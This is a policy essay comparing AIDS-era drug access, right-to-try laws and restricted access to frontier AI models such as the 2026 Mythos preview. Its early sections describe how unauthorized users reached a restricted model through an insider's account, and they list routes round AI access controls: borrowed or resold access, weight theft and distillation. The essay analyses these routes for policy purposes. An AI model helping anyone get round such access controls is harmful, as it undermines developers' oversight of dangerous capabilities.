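# Restricting Powerful Capabilities to Approved Users: Legitimacy, Leaks and Replication, from Experimental Drugs to Frontier AI

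## How restriction could lead to leaks and copies

Restricted access means making a capability available only to users whom its holder or a government has approved. Medical regulators have long kept new drugs off the market until trials have shown that they are safe and effective. Since 2019, some AI developers have withheld their strongest models for a time or offered them only to chosen partners. The gatekeeper is whoever can refuse access, whether a regulator, a manufacturer, an AI developer or a government. The approved users are the people and organisations given access.

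People without approval sometimes get access anyway. *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts that American AIDS patients in the 1980s took imported drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

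Both episodes may show that people will get hold of something valuable even when it is kept from them. But that conclusion combines several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

### The links in the claim

People will try to get or copy a restricted model only if they know they have been excluded from it. The public can't pursue a model that a laboratory uses internally and tells nobody about, but a laboratory that issues a press release naming the companies with access makes everyone else aware that they don't have it.

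The people excluded must then mind being excluded. Some will think it unfair, and others will lose too much by it. A dying patient can accept that the FDA has the right to demand trials and still order a drug from abroad because the trial will finish too late. Complaints about who decided, and how, are evidence that people think the exclusion is unfair, while spending money, taking legal risks or putting in months of work to get around it is evidence that they lose a lot by it.

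Outsiders who mind being excluded may not act on it. Those who do may campaign for official access, look for a leak, meaning restricted access or files that reach people nobody approved, or attempt replication, which is building something comparable without taking the original. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release decisions, has each actor choose how hard to pursue a substitute, meaning another adequate way of getting what the restricted capability provides. More effort brings the substitute sooner on average, but the cost grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Actors therefore try harder when access is worth more to them, when their effort is more productive or when it costs less.

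That calculation doesn't include fairness, so fairness can matter at this point only by changing one of the terms it does include. For instance, an employee who thinks the rule is reasonable may refuse to lend a login, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in.

In the last step, the gatekeeper can widen access, tighten the rule, or leave it in place while outsiders get around it. The third outcome is easy to miss because the rule itself hasn't changed.

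### The routes

Access spreads most simply when the gatekeeper approves more people or a new category of people. US patients can seek an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial through expanded access, which requires the FDA's permission, or under right-to-try laws, which do not. Neither route obliges the manufacturer to provide the drug, as NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions* explains. An AI developer can likewise admit new groups of users, as Anthropic set out to do in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

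With borrowed access, an outsider gets in through an approved user's account or systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the Mythos group did this partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told the reporter that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 chosen companies, and that each addition made a leak more likely. For example, if every insider had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting someone else in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 500 insiders and about 86% with 2,000. Widening access leaves fewer outsiders with a motive to get in, but it also adds insiders who could let them in. Commey's analysis of a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public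 does, leaves out leaks from those defenders.

In resale, an intermediary with a valid account sells use of the model to customers who could not open an account themselves. Buyers do not need technical skill or to know an approved user personally, so resale can reach far more people than a shared password.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. A thief can steal them from the developer's servers. If the developer has given copies to selected partners, any of those partners can also leak them.

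Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its files. The copier puts a large number of questions to someone else's model and trains a second model on the answers. This requires access to the original, so distillation usually depends on an ordinary account or on borrowed or resold access.

Independent replication requires nothing from the original except, perhaps, the knowledge that it can be done. Once one group has built its own version and published the weights, making it an open-weight model, others can use it without repeating the work. Commey therefore counts releases by competitors and foreign laboratories as a separate route by which outsiders can gain a capability. The model they obtain may be adequate for some purposes but not others. For example, a model good enough to find software flaws may not be good enough to carry out an intrusion or get a patch installed.

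An outsider needs only one of these routes to work, so in Commey's model the waiting time is the shortest of the waits along each route. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate of success, the rates add up. Five routes that each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year give an expected wait of two years, and closing one of them increases it only to two and a half. If a single route instead accounts for 0.4 of the total rate of 0.5 a year, closing it increases the expected wait to ten years. How much a gatekeeper gains by closing a route therefore depends on how likely outsiders were to succeed through it. These figures assume that the routes are independent, but one event, such as a published breakthrough, can speed up several at once.

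### What a gatekeeper can take back

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor its use and cut off users, including those with borrowed or resold access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access to Mythos in June 2026 after a US export order, while the industrial security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept their access to the early preview.

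However, a provider has to notice unauthorized access before it can revoke it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the forum group was still using Mythos two weeks after getting in. Closing the account also doesn't recover what users have already obtained through it. A list of software flaws remains useful, and so does a model distilled from saved answers. The distilled model is in effect a copy, though usually a partial one, that the provider can't revoke.

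A gatekeeper that gives accounts to too many people can correct the mistake, but nobody can recall copied weights. Commey's model therefore includes a one-time loss for any policy that publishes weights, and its main calculation sets that loss at zero for hosted access. The paper adds that hosted systems can also suffer lasting losses, for example if someone compromises the provider, and it varies the figure to see how much the ranking of policies changes. The sizes of these losses are assumptions that nobody has measured, but the difference in reversibility is harder to dispute.

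### Legitimacy

Whether people tolerate being denied access depends partly on whether they see the decision as legitimate, meaning that it was made fairly by someone with the right to make it. People can accept a decision as legitimate without agreeing with it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, gives the example of a person who accepts a not-guilty verdict after a fair trial but still believes the defendant did it.

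The best-known account of how to earn such acceptance comes from health-care rationing, where somebody always loses. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, began from a failure. Several countries had appointed national commissions to write down principles for setting priorities, and the principles turned out too general to settle actual cases. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how much extra weight the worst off deserve. They may nevertheless agree on a procedure. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for one, which they restated in Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*:

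- Publicity: the decider makes the grounds for the decision public.
- Relevance: the grounds are ones that the people affected can agree bear on the matter.
- Appeal: people can challenge the decision, and the decider revises it when new evidence or arguments call for that.
- Enforcement: something ensures that the other three happen. This may be voluntary or public regulation, as *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, spells out.

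The four conditions apply fairly easily to AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under published articles of the EU AI Act, with a White House executive order of June 2026, which provides for an early, nominally voluntary look at models above a classified threshold. Outsiders cannot inspect that threshold, so it fails the publicity condition outright. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, since a precise public account of what makes a model dangerous could help someone who intends harm. But a gatekeeper that relies on such reasons is asking outsiders to trust it, and the four conditions exist because that trust was lacking.

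Daniels and Sabin's claim is mainly about what people have reason to accept. It doesn't establish what people do accept, or whether meeting the conditions would reduce leaks and copying. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of local health-service bodies in England, treats actual acceptance as a question to test. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* offers some evidence from Israel, where a public committee recommends which treatments the national health system should cover. It reports steady public support for the committee, although no statute has required the committee to publish its decisions or reasons. The study attributes this support to the committee's professional focus and transparency. Practice seems to have mattered more than formal enforcement, at least for this committee.

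The framework also does not require giving excluded groups a say in decisions, which they often want. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, point out that public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy on Daniels's view. The approach addresses people who are looking for terms they can justify to one another, so an appeals procedure will not dissuade an intelligence service that wants a rival's model. Legitimacy can plausibly soften opposition from campaigners and from employees who might otherwise help them, but it does little to deter the most determined outsiders.

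### Why the record is hard to read

Any collection of famous cases will contain too many failures, because leaks get more news coverage than restrictions that work until they lapse. Ten known leaks out of twelve restrictions would support the opposite conclusion from ten out of two hundred, and nobody has a reliable count of restrictions. Leaks can also be undercounted, because a competent thief does not announce the theft. Lindner thinks China already has Mythos, reasoning that if a random forum could get in, a state could. That is a guess, but nothing in the public record could disprove it. Commey concludes only that the five model releases the paper compares illustrate differences in timing and cannot show how often anything happens.

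Another problem is that a restriction may not have caused the leaks or copies that followed it. The forum whose members reached Mythos exists to hunt for information about unreleased models, and they had already got into other unreleased Anthropic models, according to reports quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). They might well have tried to get into Mythos whatever access rules Anthropic had announced. National AI projects raise the same doubt. RUSI argues that restricting American models may push other countries towards building their own, and gives Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, as an example. But Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the Mythos restriction cannot have prompted it, though a general fear of dependence may have.

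It can also be hard to tell why a restriction was loosened. In 1988 the US government began to let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs for personal use. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* presents the change as the FDA's response to activists who had complained about crackdowns on buyers' clubs, the patient groups that import such drugs for their members. The National Research Council's chapter attributes what appears to be the same decision to a White House committee on cutting regulation. Both accounts could be true. AIDS researchers later admitted activists to their meetings, and the chapter says it is unclear whether the activists forced their way in or the researchers chose to let them in.

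Many hepatitis C patients could not afford the new drugs, because a government might license them without subsidising them. One Australian buyers' club let patients import a 12-week generic course for about US$1,000, and the imported generics cured at rates similar to the branded drugs, according to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*. *Treatment advocate tactics to expand access to antiviral therapy* adds that countries with effective clubs, including Australia and Italy, reached good price deals quickly, and argues that the clubs took some pressure off governments during negotiations. That is plausible, but a government willing to tolerate the clubs may also have been readier to strike a deal, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Better evidence that restriction leads to copying would be a copier who had no plans to copy before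 the restriction, or a similar capability that stayed open and that nobody copied.

### Where drugs and models differ

An untested drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, which gives a patient's demand for it much of its moral force. Wide access outside a trial can also affect others, by leaving the trial short of volunteers and later patients short of evidence. The patient's argument for access does not transfer to a model that can break into computer systems, because the harm can fall on others, such as a hospital that never agreed to the risk of losing its network. A gatekeeper can cite the hospital's safety as a relevant reason for refusing even a well-meaning applicant.

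Drugs are also harder to copy than AI models. Someone has to manufacture a drug, get the dose right and ship it, and patients need more when they run out. Where the law allows personal imports of hepatitis C drugs, it typically covers one to three months' supply. A government that wants to shut down an unofficial drug trade can therefore target the factories or the post. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and each copy is as good as the original and is not used up. However, running a model can take a lot of hardware. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it, so most people who could download the model could not run it.

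## AIDS drugs: buyers' clubs, protest and the parallel track

In early 1985 American doctors had no licensed drug that acted against the AIDS virus, which researchers had identified only the year before. A new drug usually took six to eight years to reach the market. Its maker first ran a small trial to check safety and find a dose (Phase I), then a larger one to see whether the drug worked (Phase II), and usually a still larger one to confirm the result (Phase III). Congress had required proof of effectiveness since 1962, after the sedative thalidomide turned out to cause birth defects. Some 20,000 Americans had received thalidomide while the FDA was still assessing it, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*, an article on drug regulation. Congress had therefore tightened the rules AIDS patients now faced partly because of the dangers of early access.

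Patients soon found other sources. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) describes couriers who took ribavirin, an antiviral that cost two dollars a box in Mexican border towns, past US customs to patients around the country. Wealthier men flew to Paris for HPA-23, which French doctors had to stop giving to some patients because it was damaging their blood and livers. News stories about these "AIDS exiles" embarrassed the FDA into allowing people with no other treatment to receive HPA-23 and other antivirals already in testing, case by case. The agency's spokesman explained that this didn't mean HPA-23 worked.

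### The AZT trial

AZT was a failed cancer drug from the 1960s. In February 1985 a researcher at the National Cancer Institute found that it stopped the AIDS virus from copying itself in a test tube. In a six-week study, it appeared to do the same in 15 of 19 patients. Some of them also felt better, but people often feel better simply because they are in a trial.

The next trial began in February 1986 and was due to end that December, according to Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids*. Margaret Fischl and colleagues published the results in *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987). They randomly assigned 282 patients with AIDS or advanced symptoms of infection to take either 250 mg of AZT (145 patients) or a placebo (137 patients) every four hours for 24 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. In September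 a monitoring board reviewed the results, and the trial ended early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. A companion paper, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), reported that the drug suppressed the bone marrow and that about a fifth of those taking it needed blood transfusions.

Until that September, someone who wanted AZT in practice had to join a trial and accept a nearly even chance of getting a placebo. The researchers used a placebo because there was no other treatment to compare AZT with, and they barred other medicines that might confuse the result. They regarded the trial as an experiment, while many patients regarded it as the only place to get the drug. The trial could show that AZT worked only if enough people in the placebo group fell ill or died. The cancer researcher Mathilde Krim called this an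 insult to morality and thought researchers could compare treated patients with the medical records of earlier ones. Douglas Richman, who ran part of the trial, replied that without a placebo group doctors would probably have discarded AZT. Its side effects showed early, but it had no effect on infections for the first six weeks and took even longer to affect survival.

Some participants improved their odds of getting AZT by pooling and sharing their capsules. In Miami, some opened the capsules and tasted the contents, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, told its chemists to make the placebo bitter too. Patients in Miami and San Francisco then took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

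Pooling drugs makes the two groups more alike, so a trial needs more time or more people to detect a difference. Patients who shared to protect themselves may therefore have prolonged the trial. But sharing of this kind hides a benefit rather than creating one. If a fifth of the placebo group had secretly taken full doses of AZT and done as well as the AZT group, the death rate among the rest would have been about 17%, rather than the 14% recorded for the whole group. Blood tests, however, found AZT in few placebo patients. John Lauritsen, a journalist who doubted that HIV caused AIDS, suggested that staff who had guessed who was on AZT might have looked after those patients better, which would exaggerate the drug's benefit. That can happen when a trial's secrecy breaks down, but it seems unlikely to explain 19 deaths in the placebo group against one in the AZT group.

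Because of this result, Burroughs Wellcome quickly offered free AZT to patients who had had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the deadliest AIDS-related infection, within the past 120 days. Doctors and patients called the cut-off arbitrary, and within weeks the company extended the offer to all 7,000 people who had ever had the pneumonia. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, two years after the test-tube result and without a Phase III trial.

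The approval was for people with AIDS. Researchers started new placebo trials in infected people who were still well or only mildly ill, and the same conflict returned. One participant who found out he was on placebo told a reporter that he had secretly started taking dextran sulfate, an unapproved imported drug. Community doctors were appalled that the trial rules barred participants from taking medicine that could prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

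### Imports, home-made drugs and home-made trials

According to an activist newsletter cited by Epstein, there were ten buyers' clubs in the United States, one in Vancouver and one in London by October 1987. Couriers flew in drugs such as dextran sulfate from Japan, and the clubs sold them cheaply and shared what they knew about them. The clubs also protected patients from some sellers of quack cures. The FDA commissioner, Frank Young, admitted that his agency was walking a fine line in leaving the clubs alone.

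Most of what the clubs sold did little against AIDS. Ribavirin, isoprinosine (sold as an immune booster) and dextran sulfate never became standard AIDS treatments, though doctors later used ribavirin against hepatitis C. Many drugs in official trials failed too. Suramin, one of the first antivirals that government researchers tried, stopped the virus in the test tube but caused adrenal failure in several patients and may have hastened some deaths. The trial's investigators argued that it had kept a harmful drug away from far more people. The clubs had no comparable way to find out that a drug was harmful.

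The best underground drug was ddC, a chemical relative of AZT. In 1990 a study of 56 patients suggested that taking ddC with AZT raised counts of helper T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, more than any earlier treatment had. Hoffmann-La Roche, which owned ddC, gave it free to more than 3,000 patients outside its trials, but only if a doctor certified that two other drugs had already failed. Unlike those two, ddC was cheap and easy to make from common ingredients. Basement laboratories made copies for the clubs, and the director of a New York club estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking them by late 1991. He had a reason to overestimate, but if he was even roughly right, more patients were taking the copies than were getting ddC free from the company.

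One San Francisco doctor said that up to 300 of his own patients were on bootleg ddC. Some doctors gave out the clubs' phone numbers, even though doctors were supposed to keep unapproved drugs from patients. The copy contained a real antiviral, although the company questioned its quality control. Patients had overestimated the benefit of combining ddC with AZT. In a larger trial that reported in 1993, 39% of patients on both drugs died or became seriously ill, against 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

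Some of those excluded also ran their own trials. Pentamidine, inhaled as a mist, looked likely to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Government researchers rated it a high priority in February 1987 but enrolled nobody in a trial until June 1988. Meanwhile, activists asked Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, to recommend the drug, and he refused because there were no data. Patients and doctors in New York then tested it themselves, and a group of San Francisco doctors compared three doses with no placebo. FDA staff visited the New York group and reviewed its methods and paperwork. In 1989 the FDA approved inhaled pentamidine based on these community trials, the first time it had relied on such evidence alone. Replicating the testing, rather than the drug, was probably the outsiders' clearest success in the AIDS story.

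### Compound Q

Martin Delaney, a business consultant in San Francisco, had once taken an experimental drug that cured his hepatitis and permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers abandoned the drug as too toxic, but he thought the cure was worth the damage. He smuggled ribavirin and in October 1985 helped found Project Inform, which set out to test drugs patients were already using. Its first plan, according to American Journalism Review, was a trial of ribavirin with or without isoprinosine in 400 volunteers.

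Project Inform's best-known experiment, in 1989, tested Compound Q, a protein from a Chinese cucumber that killed infected immune cells in the test tube. Doctors at San Francisco General Hospital had just begun giving patients a refined form of it to find out what dose they could tolerate, according to an FDA statement that June (FDA, 1989). Delaney thought the hospital's study was too small and its doses too low. In May he handed volunteers envelopes of the drug from China, a scene recorded in PBS's *The Trial of Compound Q*.

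Time's *Guerrilla Drug Trials* reported 51 patients and six doctors in the secret study, though Epstein gives 42 participants. The study had no placebo group, and patients kept taking their other medicines. Two patients went into comas. The FDA opened an investigation after reports that one participant had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Probes Underground Testing of AIDS Drug*. By September there had been two deaths. One doctor thought the first was indirectly related to the drug, and the cause of the second was still unknown. Critics told Time that Project Inform had skipped the stage that establishes a safe dose and had no outside review of its work.

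The group's main evidence of benefit, reported in The Pink Sheet's *Compound Q for AIDS*, was that a viral protein in the blood fell by half in nine of 15 patients for two or three months. Without a comparison group, this couldn't show whether the drug helped anyone live longer or stay healthier. Delaney defended the study as a test under real conditions but conceded in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

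The FDA asked Project Inform to stop its unofficial trial until it had permission, which the agency later granted. The Pink Sheet's *Genelabs GLQ223 Will Be Used in Community-Based AIDS Trial* describes the approved study, which randomly assigned patients to receive the refined drug every three weeks or every six and let them keep taking other treatments. The unofficial trial led to this official one but did little for its patients, and Compound Q never became an AIDS treatment.

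### Protest and technical standing

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, formed in New York in early 1987. On 11 October 1988 it brought about 1,500 people to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, by the estimate in ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Police arrested around 200. The protesters had five main demands, which Epstein sets out:

- Patients should get a drug as soon as Phase I had shown it to be safe and there was reason to think it would work.
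- Researchers should replace placebo trials with other designs.
- The FDA should refuse to accept trials that kept participants off medicine to prevent infections.
- Trials should admit people from every affected group, including women, drug users and people of colour.
- Medicaid and private insurers should pay for experimental treatment.

The demand for wider admission to trials addressed a real imbalance. According to later government figures, black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients but 20% of participants in the main federal trials. Many trials also turned away people who had unusual laboratory results or had already received other treatment. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an eye infection, could not join a drug trial for it because he had already tried a different drug. His roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible for something better.

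ACT UP prepared its members with a handbook of more than forty pages on drug approval, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist with twenty years' experience, taught members, but most of the group's experts began with no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Once they had learned the vocabulary, activists found that researchers felt obliged to answer their arguments.

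Government statisticians had been making some of those arguments for years. Susan Ellenberg, who advised on the design of the federal trials, picked up ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) at a conference in Montreal and later brought activists into her working group. Statisticians in the group agreed that trials could admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, as long as researchers assigned the treatments at random. Activists changed their minds as well. Jim Eigo of ACT UP came to accept that a short placebo trial could be the quickest way to settle an important question.

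Epstein attributes this success only partly to learning. Researchers needed people to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could credibly claim to know what patients would tolerate. Activists could also draw large crowds to protests. In 1990, after a demonstration at the National Institutes of Health, Fauci gave patient representatives seats on all the committees that planned the federal trials, although many researchers already on them were wary.

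### What officials offered

The first new rule, in 1987, created the treatment IND (investigational new drug), which let doctors request an unapproved drug for a patient with a life-threatening illness. The drug had to be in trials or past them, and the patient had to have no satisfactory alternative. Epstein considers this little more than a written version of the case-by-case permissions the FDA already gave, and activists weren't satisfied with it.

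In practice, the personal-import guidance of July 1988 let patients import about three months' supply of an unapproved drug if a named doctor was responsible for the treatment. Young announced it in Boston to a hostile audience, where people in the front rows held signs accusing the FDA of killing them. He told a reporter that he would not be the commissioner who robbed dying people of hope. Under the guidance, the FDA tolerated one form of unofficial supply but did not require companies to provide anything.

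The parallel track went further. Eigo and other New York activists devised it, and Fauci endorsed it in June 1989. Once a drug had passed Phase I, its manufacturer would supply it free during Phase II to people who could not or would not join the trial, for example because they failed the entry criteria or lived too far from a research centre. Fauci started with ddI, another relative of AZT. The scheme depended on the consent of the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, and later right-to-try laws would also depend on manufacturers' consent.

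The San Francisco newsletter editor John James observed that the parallel track worked only when a rich and public-spirited company was willing to give a drug away years before selling any. West Coast activists therefore asked for early permission to sell, which companies would like better. Under their proposal, the FDA would approve a drug on indirect evidence, such as a rise in helper T cells, and the company would complete further trials afterwards. An FDA advisory committee backed ddI on roughly that basis in July 1991, by five votes to two. The FDA formally adopted the idea as accelerated approval in April 1992 and used it for ddC that June.

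### Whether early access destroyed the evidence

Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, argued that supplying drugs early and widely would slow or stop trials, since anyone who could get the drug elsewhere had little reason to risk a placebo. Delaney found it offensive to restrict access in order to get people into trials. He also argued that the approach was failing, because patients who had enrolled only to get a drug were sharing pills, taking other treatments secretly, bribing their way in and dropping out once they learned they were on placebo. If these patients could get the drug some other way, the remaining volunteers would be there by choice and more likely to follow the rules. This seems to have persuaded Fauci, who said it was unnecessary to hold a gun to people's heads.

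Enrolment in federal trials was already poor before the parallel track existed. Fauci had promised 1,000 patients by the start of 1987, but that April there were 350. Money, bureaucracy and disputes with Burroughs Wellcome all contributed, and the approval of AZT forced researchers to redesign studies that had relied on placebos.

Far more people took ddI outside the trials than in them, but many of them may not have been eligible to join. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for ddI trials and found only three who were eligible. Giving free ddI to the other 147 took no participants away from the trials. The first of the large ddI trials also finished, although some of the FDA's advisers had feared that approving the drug would prevent this. The advisers saw the results in April 1992, and these supported their decision of the year before. One trial is weak evidence,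 though, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have finished if patients had had no other source of the drug.

Giving ddI to so many patients revealed less about its safety than their number suggests. The drug's most serious known danger is inflammation of the pancreas, which can kill. Doctors are more likely to notice a rare reaction when thousands of people take a drug, but these patients were already very ill, and without a comparison group nobody could tell how many of their deaths ddI had caused.

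The evidence on early AZT treatment was damaged more. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reported that, among infected people without symptoms, AIDS developed in 33 of the 428 on a placebo and in 11 of a similar-sized group on a moderate dose of AZT. The American investigators ended the trial after participants had been in it for an average of 55 weeks, and the FDA extended its approval to a group of perhaps 600,000 people. Researchers running Concorde, a similar trial in Europe, carried on but let participants switch to AZT openly. Of the 872 people assigned to wait until they had symptoms, 282 took it sooner. In 1993 the researchers reported that three-year survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 93% with delayed treatment, so the early benefit seemed to have worn off.

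Defenders of AZT could answer that so many people had switched that the two groups were no longer very different. Pill-sharing in the 1986 trial had made a large benefit look slightly smaller, but few people doubted the benefit. In Concorde, open access left it unclear whether AZT had no small lasting benefit or the trial had failed to detect one. Early access damages the evidence most when a drug does little, which is also when patients most need a trial to find that out.

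### The argument over saquinavir

Concorde also cast doubt on accelerated approval. Immediate treatment had raised helper T cell counts without improving survival, and the FDA had approved ddI and ddC largely because of such counts. The disappointing results of the ddC trial came out the same year. At a conference in Berlin, New York activists shouted at Fischl for presenting them as a partial success. The activists had helped create demand for the combination and felt that researchers and companies had misled them.

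In 1994 several of the same people, now in a breakaway organisation called the Treatment Action Group, opposed quick approval for saquinavir. It belonged to a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, which block a later step in the virus's reproduction. Hoffmann-La Roche wanted accelerated approval based on a single 24-week study. The group asked for simple trials with as many as 5,000 patients, large enough to find out whether the drugs prevented illness and death. It also wanted the company to give saquinavir to patients outside the trials in the meantime. The group still supported early access, but it asked the FDA to separate access from approval, because a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to find out how well it works.

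Project Inform and other groups fought back. A San Francisco activist, Brenda Lein, complained that the New Yorkers mostly talked to one another, while her organisation's hotline took calls from people who wanted drugs now. At an FDA meeting that September, more than forty groups gave their views, and activists from the Midwest and the South said that those on the coasts didn't represent them. The FDA kept accelerated approval and licensed saquinavir in December 1995. Supplies of the new drugs were so short that year that companies held lotteries for early access. Combinations that included protease inhibitors soon cut AIDS deaths sharply. The fear of another round of mediocre drugs, though reasonable in 1994 after two disappointments in one year, was wrong about this class.

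### How far pressure opened the gate

The biggest expansion of access, the release of AZT in September 1986, happened before ACT UP existed. It followed from a trial result, and complaints then led to broader terms. The import guidance came three months before the protest at the FDA, so that protest can't have caused it, although earlier demonstrations and the size of the underground trade may have. Young had practical reasons to allow imports, since otherwise he would have had to seize medicine from dying people when he had little else to offer them.

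Activists also had unlikely allies in conservatives at the White House and the Heritage Foundation, who wanted weaker drug regulation for their own reasons. Vice President Quayle's council on competitiveness endorsed early approval. It is hard to say how much the FDA would have conceded to either group alone.

The parallel track is the strongest evidence that pressure worked, because activists wrote the proposal and Fauci, who adopted it, said that they had changed his mind. But it depended on Fauci's willingness to listen, since Cooper heard the same arguments and was not persuaded. It also required a promising drug and a company willing to give it away. With ddC, the activist writer Michael Botkin thought the FDA had hurried approval to put the bootleggers out of business. A committee member who voted against the drug said only that the commissioner, David Kessler, clearly wanted it approved.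 Botkin's explanation fits the timing, but so does the simpler one that Kessler believed in faster approval.

Britain offers a rough comparison. Officials there had access to the same drugs and American results, but they kept the Concorde trial going and declined to license ddI on cell counts alone. Martin Hirsch, an American investigator, said he and his colleagues would have been "strung up on trees" if they had continued their own AZT trial. Britain had less activism, but it also had a much smaller epidemic and doctors who were more sceptical of treating people without symptoms. Activist pressure probably explains part of the difference, and it probably had more effect on how quickly and on what terms American patients got the drugs than on whether they got them at all.

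## Right-to-try laws: a legal right without a supply

Expanded access, the official route to an unapproved drug outside a trial, grew out of the exceptions the FDA made during the AIDS crisis. Between 2014 and 2018, campaigners persuaded 40 state legislatures, and then Congress, to pass right-to-try laws, which let some patients seek such drugs without the FDA's permission. These laws have had little visible effect, mainly because the FDA, which allows nearly every request it receives, was seldom the one refusing.

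### Who has to agree

Patients can't apply for expanded access themselves, so a request starts with a doctor. Bodie (2021), in *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress, sets out what has to happen:

1. The doctor decides that the patient has no comparable treatment and that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease.
2. The manufacturer agrees to supply the drug. The FDA has no power to make it do so.
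3. The doctor applies to the FDA, which checks that there is enough evidence to justify this use and that it won't interfere with the drug's trials.
4. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on people, reviews the treatment. Since 2017 one member has been able to do this for a single patient.

The patient must also give informed consent. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by phone, and treatment can start before the doctor notifies the ethics board. The doctor then has five working days to notify the board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork. A checklist from CLIC, which supports American research hospitals, also includes contracts to protect the manufacturer, the hospital and the patient.

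In fiscal 2023, the latest year in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, the agency received 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products and allowed 2,362 of them, or 98.5%. It allowed all 793 emergency requests for single patients. Two-thirds of the requests it didn't allow went to the part of the agency that handles vaccines, cell therapies and gene therapies. That part disallowed about 6% of its requests, compared with 0.6% for the part that handles most other drugs.

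Doctors and manufacturers see requests before the FDA does, and a company has little reason to back one it expects the agency to reject, so this high approval rate doesn't mean the FDA would allow almost anything. Advocates in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* argue that many patients face obstacles before they can apply. Paperwork used to be one of them, as the FDA estimated that the old form took a doctor eight hours. In 2015 the agency proposed a 45-minute version.

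Nobody knows how many patients manufacturers turn away, because they don't have to report refusals. But one small company, Chimerix, refused hundreds of requests for a single drug between 2012 and 2014. The FDA disallowed about 200 requests for all drugs and biological products combined in the five years to 2023.

Companies have several reasons to refuse. Early in development they make only enough of a drug for their trials, and a small firm may have no staff to spare for outside requests. Some worry, as Ellen Cooper did at the FDA, that early access will draw volunteers away from their trials. Companies also fear that the death of a very sick patient will count against the drug. According to Hobson's *The Accidental Ethicist* (2016), the FDA reviewed almost 9,000 requests from the previous decade and found two cases in which a bad reaction had interrupted a company's trials. In both cases,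 the trials resumed within months. The risk is evidently small, but a company with only one promising drug might not want to take it. The FDA may therefore be indirectly responsible for some refusals.

### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

Patients first tried to get around the FDA through the courts. The father of a young woman who had been unable to get an experimental cancer drug founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs. In 2003 the group petitioned the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I. The agency never answered the petition, but it had objected to an earlier version, saying that the plan gave almost total weight to early availability and very little to knowing what a drug did.

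The Alliance then sued. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has read this as protecting some rights that the Constitution doesn't list. The Alliance argued that one of them was the right of a dying patient with no approved options to decide, with a doctor, whether to seek a drug that had passed Phase I. It also saw that supply was a problem, and it had a plausible remedy. It challenged the rule against making a profit on experimental drugs, which it blamed for keeping many companies out of early-access programmes.

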